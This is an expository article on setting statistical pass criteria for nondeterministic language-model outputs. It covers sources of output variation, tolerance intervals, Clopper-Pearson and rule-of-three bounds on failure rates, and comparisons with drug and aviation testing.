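# Acceptance bounds for validating nondeterministic AI behaviour

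## Why outputs vary and what a pass criterion can say

Validation means showing that a product does what its users need before they rely on it. For most software, the basic tool is a test that compares the program's output for a given input with a single expected output. Such tests don't suit large language models, the AI systems that write text and code, because the same request can produce a different answer each time. Testers can still set a pass criterion for these models, but it must limit how often, or how far, outputs miss a requirement, with a stated level of confidence. This kind of criterion is called an acceptance bound.

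Drug makers' products also vary, and they handle this with statistical limits, approved ranges of operating conditions and monitoring throughout production. Whether those methods can give defensible pass criteria for AI depends first on where the variation in outputs comes from. Liang (2026) proposes a way to test business software in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, and notes that a language-model test usually combines a dataset, a grader, a tolerance threshold and a statistical decision rule, and is rarely a single exact match.

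### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, and lowering it concentrates probability on the top-scoring tokens. The decoder, the code that selects the output, then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose share of that interval contains the number. It adds the token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again.

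Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent chooses among four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

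Lowering the temperature makes the agent choose its most likely action more often, whether or not that action is correct. At temperature 1 the agent denies the request about once in fifty runs, and at 0.5 about once in a thousand. This is an improvement if looking up the order, the most likely action, is correct. If the customer's message was ambiguous and the agent should have asked for clarification, the lower temperature raises the share of wrong actions from about 86% to about 96%.

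In an agent, a system that acts through software tools, a single different token can change the rest of the run. It may turn an order lookup into an escalation, for example. The tool then returns different information, and the later steps build on it.

As the temperature approaches zero, the decoder takes the top-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. Testers have long used this setting to get repeatable output, but some current models no longer allow it. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that from Claude Opus 4.7 onward a request with a non-default temperature returns an error, and that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the same restriction for GPT-6 Astra, which also withholds token probabilities. Testers therefore have to work with the output distribution the provider serves.

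### Runs that ought to be identical

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but its outputs can still vary because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied for first place, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes, a last-digit difference is enough to swap them. According to the company Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), outputs vary in commercial services mainly because batch size changes with server load.

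Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of accelerator chip, using a single chip at a time and a common 16-bit number format. Each test prompt was a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and shared its batch with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other MMLU questions. They ran each configuration 50 times. For the ten most likely tokens at each position, they recorded the gap between the highest and lowest probability across the 50 runs. They stopped comparing once any run produced a different token, so every comparison used the same preceding text.

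About 90% of the gaps were below 0.01%, and roughly 1% reached 5%. However, about 90% of the probabilities in the sample were close to zero and had little room to move. The gaps were much larger for probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 because of the softmax. With only two candidate tokens, a small change in the score difference moves the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times that change, which is a factor of 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Rounding noise therefore matters mainly when no token is clearly the most likely. The gaps grew with batch size and barely differed between chips or models, including four sizes of one model from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues used only English exam questions and did not test very large models that run across many chips, where they expect additional variation.

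Outputs can also vary because of the server's cache, a store of intermediate results that the server reuses when a new request begins with text it has already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ruled out batching by sending requests one at a time, with greedy decoding and a fixed seed, over 80 multi-step tool-use episodes. With cache reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token and every probability in all ten configurations. With reuse on, one model's episodes differed from the recomputed version in 37.4% of cases at 16-bit precision and 82.5% at four-bit. The server was deterministic given the state of its cache, but a user neither sees that state nor sends it with the request.

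In the same experiment, individual answers to a separate set of school mathematics problems changed between right and wrong in both directions, with no detectable net change in accuracy. This is the most useful of the results for writing a pass criterion. Outputs can differ from run to run while the proportion of failures stays about the same, and an acceptance bound needs only that proportion to be stable.

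### What a fixed seed settles

A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator. With the same seed, model, prompt, settings and arithmetic, the decoder makes the same draws from the same probabilities, so it produces the same text. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, however, offers only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, and a fingerprint code that changes when the company alters its systems. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* calls some variability "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and Cohere warns that a model update may invalidate a seed.

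Even if the promise held perfectly, a seed would reproduce only a single draw, so rerunning it could not show how often something goes wrong. The toy agent denies 1.9% of requests at temperature 1, but if the chosen seed happens to yield an order lookup, a thousand reruns will yield a thousand lookups and no information about the denials. The result also doesn't carry over to other prompts, because rewording the message changes the probabilities, so the same random numbers pick different tokens. Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs for diagnosis, when an engineer wants to replay an incident or check whether a code change altered behaviour.

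### Draws, prompts and service changes

Repeated draws on one prompt are one source of variation, and differences between prompts are another. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates them with a standard identity. If $A$ is the score on a question $x$ with random draw $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

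The first term on the right is the spread of average scores between questions. The second is the average spread of repeated answers to the same question.

The split matters even when two assistants have the same failure rate and total variance. One might fail 2% of the time on every prompt, while the other fails every time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. A tester who runs a single prompt a thousand times will get a good estimate of the failure rate for the first assistant, but either 0% or 100% for the second.

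With $N$ questions drawn at random and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the average score is $(B + W/K)/N$, where $B$ is the variance between questions and $W$ is the variance among answers to the same question. More answers per question reduce only the $W$ term, so for a fixed total number of answers, the estimate is most precise when each answer is to a new question. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations, the share of variance that lies between tasks, of 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark, depending on the model. Rerunning the same tasks could therefore remove at most 41% of the variance in the average score at a correlation of 0.59, and at most 5% at 0.95. In 12,000 samples on one creative task, inventing uses for plastic bottles, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed 10.56% to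 33.70% of the variance to repeated draws from one model on one prompt, which includes any effects of server load.

The service can also change. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, counts the model's weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), decoding settings, document retrieval, filters, caching and routing as parts of the configuration under test. Some of these change without the customer doing anything. OpenAI replaced the model behind its "chat-latest" name on October 7 and again on November 24, 2026. On September 25 it fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in two models, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A tester can sample draws and prompts, and even hardware noise if the test runs on the live service, but can't sample future updates, so a pass criterion has to name the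 version it covers.

### The terms of a pass criterion

A demand is one unit of use, such as a question, a conversation or a complete agent task, that ends in success or failure. The judge, which reliability engineers call an oracle, is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output is a failure. Both the judge and what counts as a failure need to be defined in advance. Zhao distinguishes actual failures from the judge's decisions because a judge can miss real failures and flag acceptable answers.

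The operational profile is the set of demands a system meets in use, with the frequency of each. The failure rate is the probability that a demand drawn from a stated population ends in the defined failure. If $P(d)$ is the frequency of demand $d$ and $p(d)$ the chance that it ends in failure, the failure rate is

$$\sum_d P(d)\,p(d)$$

Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of simple demands and 10% of hard ones. Its overall failure rate is 1.9% if one demand in ten is hard and 2.8% if two in ten are, even though the assistant has not changed.

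The confidence level is a property of the procedure that produces the bound. If a tester repeated the whole test many times and computed a 95% upper confidence bound each time, at least 95% of those bounds would be at or above the true failure rate. For a single test, the upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the results at that confidence level.

### Finding faults and accepting a system

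Much AI testing has a purpose other than acceptance. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which is done to find failures so that engineers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which is done to judge whether the evidence supports a stated level of risk in ordinary use. Zhao compares this to learning to drive, where an instructor drills the hard manoeuvres and an examiner follows a protocol meant to resemble normal driving.

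The number of faults found in testing is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

By the same reasoning, a model's failure on 30% of a set of deliberately difficult prompts does not show that it fails 30% of the time in use. Zhao considers benchmarks of deliberately challenging tasks closer to debugging than to acceptance, though a benchmark can support acceptance if its tasks are tied to actual use and to a definition of failure. One test can serve both purposes if the tester knows how far it departs from the operational profile. For example, if a type of dispute makes up 2% of use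 but 20% of the test, the tester gives each result of that type a weight of one tenth. This reweighting cannot account for demands that the test left out.

### A support assistant on trial

Zhao's example is a customer-support assistant that reads a restricted account summary and policy documents, answers billing questions and can recommend handing the case to a person. It cannot act on an account. It passes only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures per billing conversation is below 2.5% for a stated customer population and service version.

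| Part of the criterion | What it fixes | What stays undefined without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated customers | The mix of disputes, through the operational profile | Whose experience the rate describes |
| Stated version | The model, prompt, retrieval and other settings under test | Whether the result survives an update |
| Per billing conversation | The demand, from a new dispute to an answer, escalation, abandonment or turn limit | What the percentage is a percentage of |
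| Serious failures | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account data, a false report that the dispute is resolved | Whether a clumsy sentence counts |
| One-sided 95% upper confidence bound | The strength of evidence | Whether a short, lucky test is enough |
| Below 2.5% | The failure rate the operator will tolerate | Whether a given result means pass or fail |

The choice of unit often gets too little care. If the 2.5% applied to each message, and messages failed independently, a ten-message conversation would contain at least one failure about 22% of the time. The criterion also needs a confidence level, because an assistant with a true failure rate of 5% will get through twenty conversations without a failure more than a third of the time, giving an observed rate of zero. The bound is one-sided because only an underestimate of the failure rate is dangerous here. The upper end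 of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval is a stricter limit, equivalent to a one-sided bound at 97.5%.

The sentence doesn't mention the judge, which Zhao describes in an accompanying record. Experts audit a sample of conversations and use it to calibrate an automated judge. The record also includes a version number for the scoring rules, because changing the rules can change the measured failure rate even when the assistant stays the same. It also gives a review date and lists the changes that call for a new assessment.

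Zhao then supposes a test with an estimated serious-failure rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The assistant does not pass because the upper bound is above 2.5%, even though the estimate is below it. The evidence is too weak to rule out a true rate above 2.5%, but it doesn't show that the true rate is that high. The methods for calculating such bounds come from the theory of tolerance intervals and binomial limits.

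These numbers are all illustrative. Zhao calls the threshold hypothetical and has not tried the full method on a real service. A 2.5% limit would allow a serious failure in up to one in forty billing conversations, and an operator using it would have to justify that limit given the safeguards and human review in the rest of the workflow.

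## Tolerance intervals and upper bounds on failure rates

A tester can calculate three intervals from a sample of scored outputs. A confidence interval covers the average score, a prediction interval covers the next score, and a tolerance interval covers a stated share of all the scores the system would produce. An acceptance bound on scores requires a tolerance interval because users receive individual outputs, not averages. When the judge records only success or failure, the tester needs an upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

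### Three intervals from twenty scores

Suppose a judge scores twenty randomly chosen support conversations from 0 to 100. The scores have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5, and they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Only low scores matter for acceptance, so each interval has a lower limit and no upper one. At 95% confidence the limits are:

| Interval | What it covers | Calculation | Lower limit |
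|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The true average score | 80 − 1.729 × 5 / √20 | 78.1 |
| Prediction | The next conversation's score | 80 − 1.729 × 5 × √(1 + 1/20) | 71.1 |
| Tolerance | At least 95% of all scores | 80 − 2.396 × 5 | 68.0 |

The factor 1.729 comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the small sample. The confidence limit of 78.1 applies only to the average score. If the true mean and standard deviation match the sample's, about 35% of conversations score below 78.1.

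The prediction limit holds 95% of the time over many repetitions in which a tester scores twenty conversations and then one more. In any one repetition, though, the twenty scores may be unusually good, and then well over 5% of later conversations will fall below the limit. The tolerance limit is lower because it allows for that bad luck. It carries two percentages: the content $P$, which is the share of outputs that must score at least $L$, and the confidence level $1-\alpha$:

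$$\Pr\big(\text{share of outputs scoring at least } L \text{ is } \ge P\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With both at 95%, engineers call $L$ a 95/95 limit.

For normal scores with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the limit is $L = \bar{x} - ks$. Young (2017), in *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package*, gives the exact factor:

$$k = \frac{t_{n-1;\,1-\alpha}\big(\sqrt{n}\,z_P\big)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

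Here $z_P$ is the value below which a share $P$ of a standard normal distribution lies, which is 1.645 for 95%, and $t$ is a quantile of the noncentral t distribution, a skewed version of Student's t. For a 95/95 limit, $k$ is 2.911 with ten scores and 2.396 with twenty. It falls towards 1.645 as the sample grows, because the mean and spread are estimated more precisely.

### Scores that don't follow a bell curve

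An assistant that handles most conversations well and a few very badly will have scores with two peaks. Suppose eighteen of the twenty conversations score 90 and two score 10. The mean is then 82 and the standard deviation 24.6, so the formula gives a limit of 82 − 2.396 × 24.6, or about 23. The tester would report with 95% confidence that at least 95% of conversations score 23 or more, even though 10% of the sample scored 10.

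More data won't fix this, because $k$ shrinks as the sample grows. With a very large sample, the limit lies above the lower peak whenever that peak contains less than 27% of conversations.

A cap on the scale causes a milder error. Suppose the maximum score is 100 and the points lost follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5, so most conversations score near the maximum. The mean score is 95 and the standard deviation is 5. As the sample grows, the lower limit approaches 86.8, but 7.1% of conversations score below that instead of the intended 5%. The matching upper limit would be 103.2, which is above the maximum score.

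Even a modest departure from the bell curve affects the result. In *Tolerance Intervals Using Dirichlet Processes*, a paper on drug development, Choi, Pourmohamad and Sansó (2025) simulated 10,000 samples at each of several sizes and counted how often a normal 95/95 limit covered less than 95% of the population. On normal data this happened about 5% of the time, as intended. On data from the Laplace distribution, which is also symmetrical with a single peak but has heavier tails, it happened in about 11% of samples at sizes from 10 to 100, and in 7.7% at 1,000.

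### The lowest of 59

A tester can avoid assuming any shape by using the lowest score in the sample as the limit. Let $q$ be the score that separates the worst 5% of outputs from the rest. Each randomly drawn output has a 95% chance of scoring above $q$, so $n$ independent outputs all do so with probability $0.95^n$. Otherwise at least one of them comes from the worst 5%, and then at least 95% of all outputs score as high as the lowest one in the sample, or higher. The confidence level is therefore

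$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which is 94.9% for 58 outputs and 95.2% for 59. The twenty conversations above would give only 64%. The rule goes back to work by the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941, and Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*, give the general form, $n \ge \ln(\alpha)/\ln(P)$. To cover 99% of outputs at 95% confidence, a tester needs 299.

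If at least 95% of conversations must score 60 or more, the system passes when the lowest of 59 scores is at least 60. The test doesn't limit how low the remaining 5% can score.

With more outputs, the tester can set aside some of the worst. Choi and colleagues show that the 95/95 limit is the second most extreme value in a sample of 100 and the 39th most extreme in a sample of 1,000. In their simulations, these limits covered less than 95% of the distribution in 3.6% to 4.7% of samples, whether the data were normal or Laplace.

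A limit set without assuming a distribution is often too strict and always unstable from one sample to the next. Nuclear engineers use the 59-sample rule in safety analysis, taking the worst result from 59 runs of a simulation as the limit. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) warn in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* that this limit tends to overpredict the 95th percentile substantially. This is because, on average, only one further output in 60 will be worse than the worst of 59, whereas one in 20 exceeds the 95th percentile.

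Pál and Makai (2013) object in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis* that the method is hard to repeat, because a second set of runs has an even chance of producing a worse extreme than the first. A tester who required each retest to match the previous test's lowest score would fail an unchanged system half the time.

Some newer methods need fewer samples. Pourmohamad and colleagues estimate the percentile from the whole sample, then use resampling to adjust the width of the estimate until the limits reach the stated confidence. For a 90/90 limit on 22 values from a heavy-tailed distribution, their upper limit averaged 4.9, compared with 9.4 for the classical method, and both methods covered the true percentile about as often as they should. But their proof applies to large samples and assumes that values are spread continuously around the percentile. A five-point rating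 scale does not meet that assumption, and neither do two-peaked scores if the percentile falls in the gap between the peaks.

Choi and colleagues first guess the distribution, which lets them compute a limit from ten values. When they guessed a normal distribution and the data were Laplace, that limit fell short in 59% of samples. For an acceptance test that outsiders have to trust, collecting 59 independent outputs will usually be easier than defending such a guess.

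### Counting failures

Many requirements have no score, only success or failure. If demands are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the number of failures in $n$ demands follows the binomial distribution. After $x$ failures, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound $p_U$ is the failure rate at which $x$ or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,p_U^{\,k}\,(1-p_U)^{n-k} = \alpha$$

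At any higher rate, a result this good would be even less likely. The bound keeps its stated confidence level whatever the true rate is. With no failures the sum has a single term, $(1-p_U)^n = \alpha$, and so

$$p_U = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

If a system has no failures in 59 demands, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is 4.95%. This is equivalent to the 59-sample rule when every score below the required minimum counts as a failure.

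Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply Clopper-Pearson intervals to harmful outputs. They sample many answers to one fixed prompt and have a classifier label each as harmful or harmless. Their intervals are two-sided, so they use $\alpha/2$ in place of $\alpha$. In their example, a model gave no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0, and the 99% confidence interval jumped as harmful answers appeared. The interval applies only to that prompt, so bounding the failure rate in use requires drawing new demands from the operational profile.

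Zhao's support assistant passes if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5% of billing conversations. With no serious failures, the bound is 2.51% after 118 conversations and 2.49% after 119, so the smallest test that allows no serious failures needs 119 conversations. This test protects customers, because an assistant with a true rate of 2.5% passes only 4.9% of the time. But it also rejects an assistant with a true rate of 1%, well within the requirement, about 70% of the time, because the chance of 119 conversations without a serious failure is only $0.99^{119}$, or about 30%.

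To pass good systems more often, the tester has to allow some failures and collect more conversations. These are the smallest plans that keep the upper bound below 2.5%:

| Serious failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2.5% | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 4.9% | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 188 | 5.0% | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 250 | 5.0% | 54% | 87% |

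The plan would need roughly 470 conversations, with up to six failures allowed, for an assistant with a 1% failure rate to pass about 80% of the time. Twelve failures in 667 conversations would give Zhao's failing result, an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%. With nine failures, the upper bound would have been 2.3% and the assistant would have passed.

The tester must choose the plan before seeing any results. Suppose a tester plans to run 119 conversations and accept the assistant if none fails. After seeing one failure, the tester decides to continue to 188 and accept the assistant if there are no more. An assistant with a true failure rate of 2.5% now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.5%. A second stage is legitimate if the plan includes it from the start and the calculations account for it.

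### The drug industry's test for single doses

A batch of tablets can have the right average dose and still contain tablets that are too weak or too strong. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, has a two-stage test for this that it has harmonised with the European and Japanese pharmacopoeias. Under USP's *Uniformity of Dosage Units* (2023), a laboratory takes at least 30 units from the batch. It measures the drug content of ten of them as a percentage of the amount on the label, and calculates an acceptance value:

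$$AV = |M - \bar{x}| + ks$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean content, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $k$ is 2.4 for ten units. For a product with the usual target of 100%, the reference value $M$ equals the mean if the mean lies between 98.5% and 101.5%; otherwise it equals the nearer limit. The first term therefore penalises a batch whose average is off target, and the second penalises spread.

The batch passes at once if the acceptance value is 15.0 or less. With a mean of 97% and a standard deviation of 5, the value is 1.5 + 12, or 13.5, and the batch passes. With a standard deviation of 6, the value is 15.9, so the laboratory measures the other 20 units and recalculates the value over all 30 with $k$ = 2.0. To pass at this stage, the batch needs a value of 15.0 or less, and no unit may differ from $M$ by more than 25% of $M$.

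The absolute limit on single units applies only in the second stage. The first stage doesn't need it, because in a sample of ten no value can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. If the acceptance value is within 15.0, none of the ten can be more than about 18 percentage points from $M$. In a sample of thirty, a single value can lie up to 5.3 standard deviations from the mean, so one tablet could be almost 40 percentage points from $M$ with the acceptance value still within 15.0.

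Passing this test is weaker evidence than meeting a 95/95 limit. Its factor of 2.4 for ten units is below the 2.911 that Young gives for even a one-sided 95/95 limit. The standards body ASTM warns, in *Standard Practice for Demonstrating Capability to Comply with the Test*, that passing once gives no statistical assurance that the batch meets its quality criteria. ASTM's procedure sets an acceptance region for the sample's mean and standard deviation. If a manufacturer's results fall inside it, the manufacturer can say, with a stated confidence, that a future sample from the same lot has at least a stated probability of passing the USP test.

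For an AI system, a similar pair of limits would apply to a model version instead of a batch. One would cover ordinary quality, and the other would cover single outputs that no user should receive, such as another customer's account data. The limit on mean and spread would work poorly here, since scores may be capped or have two peaks. A limit on the share of low-scoring outputs could replace it without assuming a shape for the score distribution.

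The limit on single units would carry over, but it would need a much larger sample. Tablets in a batch come from the same blend and the same press, so a wide spread among thirty of them gives some warning of an extreme one. High helpfulness scores in other conversations are no evidence against a privacy breach, because a breach is a separate kind of failure from low helpfulness. Requiring no breach in thirty conversations is therefore only a small zero-failure plan. Its upper bound on the breach rate is 9.5%, and an assistant that discloses private data in one conversation in a hundred would pass 74% of the time.

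A tester could apply both limits to the same 119 conversations. The assistant would pass if it had no serious failures and at most six conversations scoring below 60. A pass would put 95% upper bounds of 2.5% on the rate of serious failures and 10% on the rate of poor conversations. Because the assistant has to meet both limits, the chance of accepting one that breaks either stays below 5%. However, a good assistant could fail the test on either limit.

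### Turns from the same conversation

These sample sizes all assume independent samples. Turns in one conversation share a customer, a dispute and the earlier text, so a mistake in one turn makes mistakes in the others more likely. Suppose a tester judges 2,000 turns from 200 conversations of ten turns each, and the outcomes of any two turns in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5.

If a single turn's outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $m$ turns with correlation $\rho$ has variance

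$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in brackets is 1 for independent turns and 5.5 here. The effective sample size, the number of independent turns that would carry the same information, is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{2000}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 364$$

Longer conversations would hardly help, because at this correlation 200 conversations provide at most as much information as 400 independent turns, however many turns each one has.

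If none of the 2,000 turns failed, a tester who ignored the correlation would report an upper bound of 0.15% per turn. Using the effective sample size of 364 gives 0.82%. That figure is approximate, because the effective sample size comes from the variance of an average, while the Clopper-Pearson formula requires independent trials. A test without failures also does not show how strongly failures cluster, so the tester would have to get the correlation from another source.

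It is safer to count each whole conversation as one demand, as Zhao does. If 200 independent conversations produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5% of conversations, and the tester doesn't need to know the correlation between turns.

Repeated runs of one task raise the same problem. At a correlation of 0.95, the highest in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ten runs of a task give about as much information as one. Outcomes can also be dependent across separate conversations, for example when these draw on the same faulty policy document, or across tasks given to agents that influence each other.

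### What SafeLLM4SE would require

Published evaluations often omit the details needed to calculate any of these bounds. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes a minimum reporting standard for tests of language models on software engineering tasks. In its invented example, one of three models ranks first on a single run, with a success rate of 66%, but last over 100 runs, with an average of 33%.

Evaluators would have to report each system's quality, such as the average success rate; its stability, such as the standard deviation between runs; and a confidence interval for each main result, normally at 95%. They would also record the number of runs, the stopping rule, the model version and provider, the temperature, the exact prompts and the date. They would include the version of the benchmark and its tests, the number of tokens generated and, where the provider supports one, the random seed.

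Ortin has the evaluator set a minimum number of runs, a target width for the confidence interval and a token budget, then keep running until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. For pass/fail results, the method uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that works better for pass rates near 0% or 100% than the simplest textbook formula.

Ortin demonstrates the method on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests, using a temperature of 2.0 to exaggerate the variation. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the interval reached the target width of one percentage point after the minimum of 30 full runs. The average success rate was 93.4%, with an interval from 92.9% to 93.8%. The smaller open model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B required 67 runs and averaged 82.4%, with an interval from 81.9% to 82.9%.

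These narrow intervals describe further runs on the same 164 problems and leave out the variation between problems. If the problems were a random sample from a larger population, Ortin's figures for Gemini would imply a margin of about ±3.2 percentage points, compared with ±0.4 in the published interval. A buyer who wants to know how well the model will do on new programming tasks needs the wider margin.

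The proposal would make evaluations much easier to check, but it isn't an acceptance test. It sets no threshold for passing and doesn't correct for correlated turns. It calls for a confidence interval for the average but leaves percentiles optional.

The Wilson interval is slightly too lenient for a zero-failure plan. If it were used as a one-sided 95% bound, the support assistant would pass after 106 clean conversations instead of 119, and an assistant with a true failure rate of 2.5% would pass 6.8% of the time.

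The stopping rule also needs care. With Ortin's illustrative target width of ten percentage points, sampling would stop after 35 runs if the system never failed, and the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate would still be 8.2%. To use adaptive sampling for acceptance, an evaluator would have to derive the target width from the failure rate the operator can tolerate, and allow for repeated looks at the data.

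## How many samples a rare failure needs

If $n$ independent demands all succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. A tester therefore needs about three million successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million.

### The rule of three

For a test without failures, the binomial bound is the rate $p_U$ that satisfies $(1-p_U)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives

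$$n\ln(1-p_U) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$$

For small rates, $\ln(1-p_U)$ is almost exactly $-p_U$, and so

$$p_U \approx \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n successes and no failures. The rule errs on the safe side by slightly overstating the bound. After 20 successes it gives 15%, when the exact figure is 13.9%, and after 300 the two almost agree. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more samples. Lowering the limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

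Dividing three by the limit gives the approximate size of a zero-failure plan. The table below gives the sizes, times and costs of such plans for a support assistant. It assumes, for illustration, that the tester can run 100 conversations a minute at five cents each, and that an expert takes five minutes to read one and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Limit on the failure rate | Conversations without a failure | Running time | Running cost | Expert reading time |
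|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 minutes | $15 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 minutes | $150 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 hours | $1,500 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 3 weeks | $150,000 | 125 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 57 years | $150 million | 125,000 years |

A hundred times the computing capacity would cut the 57 years to about seven months. Reading the conversations is harder to speed up, so beyond a few thousand, an automated judge has to do most of it. Methods that steer sampling towards likely failures can reduce the number of samples needed, but they require further assumptions.

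Like the 119-conversation plan for a 2.5% limit, the plans in the table reject many good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, completes 299 conversations without a failure only 22% of the time, because $0.995^{299}$ is 0.22. A system whose failure rate is a fraction $f$ of the limit passes with a probability of about $0.05^f$, which is 74% at a tenth of the limit. A developer who wants a 95% chance of passing needs a system with a failure rate about 1/58 of the limit.

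The 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 if the plan allows one failure, 6.3 if it allows two and 7.8 if it allows three. For the 1% limit, allowing one failure requires 473 conversations, and the assistant with a 0.5% failure rate still passes only 32% of the time.

### A billion uses a day

Whether one in a million is strict enough depends on how much people use the system. At a billion uses a day, that rate produces 1,000 failures a day. An operator who will accept one failure a day would need a limit of one in a billion. A person who uses the system ten times a day has about a 0.4% chance of meeting a failure within a year at one in a million.

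Heavy use also produces evidence quickly. A service used a billion times a day reaches three million uses in just over four minutes. But that evidence comes only after release, when the failures affect real users, and someone still has to judge the outcomes.

Aviation has long used limits near one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An airliner also has many critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

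### Why testing alone falls short

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence would take three times as long.

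They found one exception. If a system receives $K$ inputs an hour during a mission of $t$ hours, and testing one input takes time $R$, the expected time to find a failure is about

$$\frac{RKt}{P}$$

where $P$ is the permitted probability of failure per mission. A flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so testers gain nothing. A system that receives one input a month is different, because at a tenth of a second per test the expected time drops to 16 days.

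Many AI systems fall under this exception, since testers can run thousands of conversations in parallel without waiting for customers to start them. However, Butler and Finelli point out that $R$ includes the time it takes to judge each answer. If a person spent five minutes on each one, the 16 days would become 130 years.

Even if developers fix faults and extrapolate the improvement, reaching the required reliability can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six bug removals. At ten inputs a second, the mission requirement allows a failure probability of about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the developer would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take an average of 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix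 can introduce a new fault, which might be worse than the old one.

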